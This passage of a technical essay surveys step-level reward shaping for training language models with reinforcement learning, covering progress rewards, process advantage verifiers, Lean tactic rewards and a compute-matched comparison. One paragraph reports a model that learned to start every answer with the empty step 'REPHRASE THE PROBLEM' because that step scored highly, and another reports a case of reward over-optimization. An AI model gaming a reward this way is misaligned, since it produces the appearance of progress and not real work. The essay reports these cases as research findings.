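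This experiment did not quite test exact preservation, because Jeon and colleagues used undiscounted differences in potential while discounting the return by 0.99. They did so because training was unstable with the proper discount in the shaping formula. The earlier formula for mismatched discounts shows that this leaves the direct reward at one hundredth of the potential's weight, which is small enough to explain why even a tenfold change in the weight did little harm.

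### When every attempt fails

Shaping with full returns adds nothing on problems the model never solves, which is why TEV keeps the potential at the end of a failed run. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) does the same for reasoning problems. A language model extracts $n$ intermediate results from a reference solution, and the potential is how many of them the attempt has reached. An attempt that reaches the final answer is counted as reaching all $n$, even if it took another route. As in TEV, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged on any problem the model can solve.

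Fu and colleagues also calculate how much clearer the learning signal becomes. Suppose a problem has $n$ parts and the model completes each with probability $p$ once it has completed the parts it depends on. With the outcome reward alone, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks like $p^{n/2}$. At $p = 0.5$, going from 5 parts to 20 reduces the ratio by a factor of about 180, so an equally reliable estimate needs about 33,000 times as many attempts. If each attempt is scored by the fraction of parts it completes, the ratio shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With credit for each turn, it shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, and it grows like $\sqrt{n}$ when the parts are independent.

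In experiments on synthetic tasks, training with the outcome reward needed exponentially more attempts as the number of parts grew. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, training with the outcome reward did not improve the model, while training with the progress reward raised success rates when the model had a larger token budget at test time.

### Immediate credit

A more common departure in text is immediate credit, where each step is credited only with its own reward, so no later reward cancels the change in potential. Delta's published update and MONA also use immediate credit.

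The best-known example is from October 2024. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step by how much it improves the chance of success of a second model, the prover. They train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict this change. If $\pi$ is the learner and $\mu$ the prover, the update multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a).$$

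The prover has to differ from the learner. With $\mu = \pi$, the weight becomes

$$Q^\pi + \alpha(Q^\pi - V^\pi) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi,$$

and the last term is a baseline. Setlur and colleagues say the update is then exactly the one for the outcome reward. More precisely, it is $1+\alpha$ times as large, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

The prover should also be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that always fails gives every step an advantage of zero, and so does one that can recover from any mistake. Suppose a step raises the learner's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. If the prover is the learner with four attempts and a perfect way to pick the best, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step's advantage is 0.42. With 32 attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, and the advantage is only 0.03. When Setlur and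 colleagues used PAVs to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked best.

They also state a theorem in which a prover helps more if its advantages vary more between steps. The proof in their appendix loses a minus sign. For one small update with learning rate $\kappa$, a direct calculation gives the improvement from a single prefix as

$$\kappa\Big(\text{Var}_\pi[A^\pi] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\pi A^\mu]\Big).$$

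The prover therefore helps the next update only if its advantages agree with the learner's. Suppose the learner succeeds equally often after two openings, but the prover succeeds only after one. Moving the learner towards that opening doesn't raise its success rate at first. It may help later if the learner discovers how to finish from there, so the reason to use a separate prover is exploration.

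### What the prover does to the optimum

If the trainer used full returns, the prover would have no such influence. Each advantage is a difference in the prover's value, and a finished response has a value equal to its outcome. The advantages therefore telescope:

$$\sum_k A^\mu(s_k,a_k) = R(x,y) - V^\mu(x).$$

This is the same total as in the scaling trap, so without a KL penalty the optimal policies would stay the same, and the prover would act only as a baseline.

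With immediate credit, the prover can change which step the update favours. Suppose the learner succeeds 90% of the time after one step and 80% after another, but the prover's advantage is 0.6 higher for the second. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the first step is 0.1 higher in $Q^\pi$ but 0.3 lower in the weighted prover advantage, so the update favours the worse step by 0.2. Setlur and colleagues used much larger weights in training, 5 for their 2-billion-parameter model and 3 for the 9-billion one. At $\alpha = 5$, the prover's advantage only has to be just over 0.02 higher for the second step to outweigh the 0.1 difference in $Q^\pi$.

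This kind of reversal requires a learner that still makes mistakes. If a step makes a correct answer impossible, the prover can't succeed after it either, so the step gets the lowest advantage available. We can then work backwards from the end of the response to show that, if the prover's values are exact and nothing limits the learner, preferring the step with the highest combined weight always leads to a correct answer when one is possible. The prover then affects only which correct solution the learner writes. In practice, learners have limited capacity and PAVs make errors, so neither assumption holds.

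### Results with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models on MATH, starting from versions already fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training with PAVs improved accuracy by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model, both more than 7 points above training with outcome rewards alone. It also needed five to six times fewer samples to match the accuracy of outcome-only training. The best prover for both learners was the 2B model before this training, although both learners soon became better than it. The PAV-trained 2B model also did better when allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem, as expected if the prover helps exploration.

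The sample count leaves out the sampling needed to train the verifier. To label its training data, Setlur and colleagues sampled 20 continuations from each of more than 300,000 prefixes, or about six million continuations. The 2B training run used about 320,000 responses, from 10,000 updates of 32 responses each. They reused the verifier across runs, but a single run would not save enough samples to make up for those used in labeling.

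Another of their experiments shows that a baseline can determine whether a model learns. They replaced the advantage $A^\mu$ with $Q^\mu$, the prover's chance of success after the step. The two differ by $V^\mu(s)$, which depends only on the prefix, so the expected update is the same. But the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never recovered. A strong prover can succeed after this empty step, so the step got a high score every time the model wrote it. Subtracting the prover's chance of success before the step reduces that score to about zero. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to variance.

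### Tactic rewards in Lean

Kim and Yun apply immediate credit to formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A proof is a series of commands called tactics. If the whole proof is valid, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If the proof fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05 each, and the rest get −0.1. The trainer subtracts the share of valid proofs in the group from each tactic's reward. It then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic.

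They trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 problems with four attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts on two benchmarks, with standard deviations.

| Training reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
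| Outcome only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Outcome and tactics, return-based credit | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| Outcome and tactics, immediate credit | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| The same, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |

Immediate credit did best of the three main methods on MiniF2F, but the margins are small. Its 1.4-point lead over the outcome reward at 32 attempts is three or four of the benchmark's 244 problems. The comparison with return-based credit doesn't test the potential form, because a valid proof earns 1 per tactic and so its return grows with its length, as in any unadjusted sum of step rewards.

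In the last row, every tactic in a failed proof earns −0.1, so the tactic rewards only repeat the outcome at the first token of each tactic and give no information about where the proof went wrong. Yet this version had the highest MiniF2F score at 32 attempts, so much of the gain there may come from giving more weight to the tokens that choose a tactic. The location of the error seems to matter more on ProofNet, where the full method did about a point better.

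### A comparison at equal cost

The most thorough test on language models is *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), which reports 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. For its main step reward, the paper cuts each solution at five points and samples four continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of success. Each segment gets immediate credit for the change in this estimate, on top of the usual GRPO advantage. Because the learner is its own prover, the earlier argument implies that the step reward should leave the direction of the expected update roughly unchanged, apart from the effects of GRPO's normalization. The experiment therefore approximately measures how much a less noisy update helps.

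The table shows accuracy on held-out MATH problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B, relative to training on the outcome reward alone.

| What the two methods have in common | Difference with the step reward |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The step reward helps per update, but the continuations make up 91% of generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, the outcome-only run makes 584 updates and the step-reward run makes 50. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four narrows the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time. Singh and colleagues also tried step rewards from a learned critic, which needs no continuations. None of the four variants they tested beat outcome-only training given the same training time.

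Even the gain per update was not reliable. In a separate set of runs with a higher learning rate, accuracy with a low weight on the step reward was within 3 points of accuracy with the outcome reward, while a high weight lowered it by 12.4 points. With the high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the step reward's update still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a low weight. Singh and colleagues think the training over-optimized the reward. If so, a step reward can lower accuracy when its weight is too large, even if its updates point in the right direction.

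Training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time worked better and required less extra compute. At equal tokens, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the same model and 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B. This method needs no step rewards, only a quick prediction for each candidate problem before training on it.
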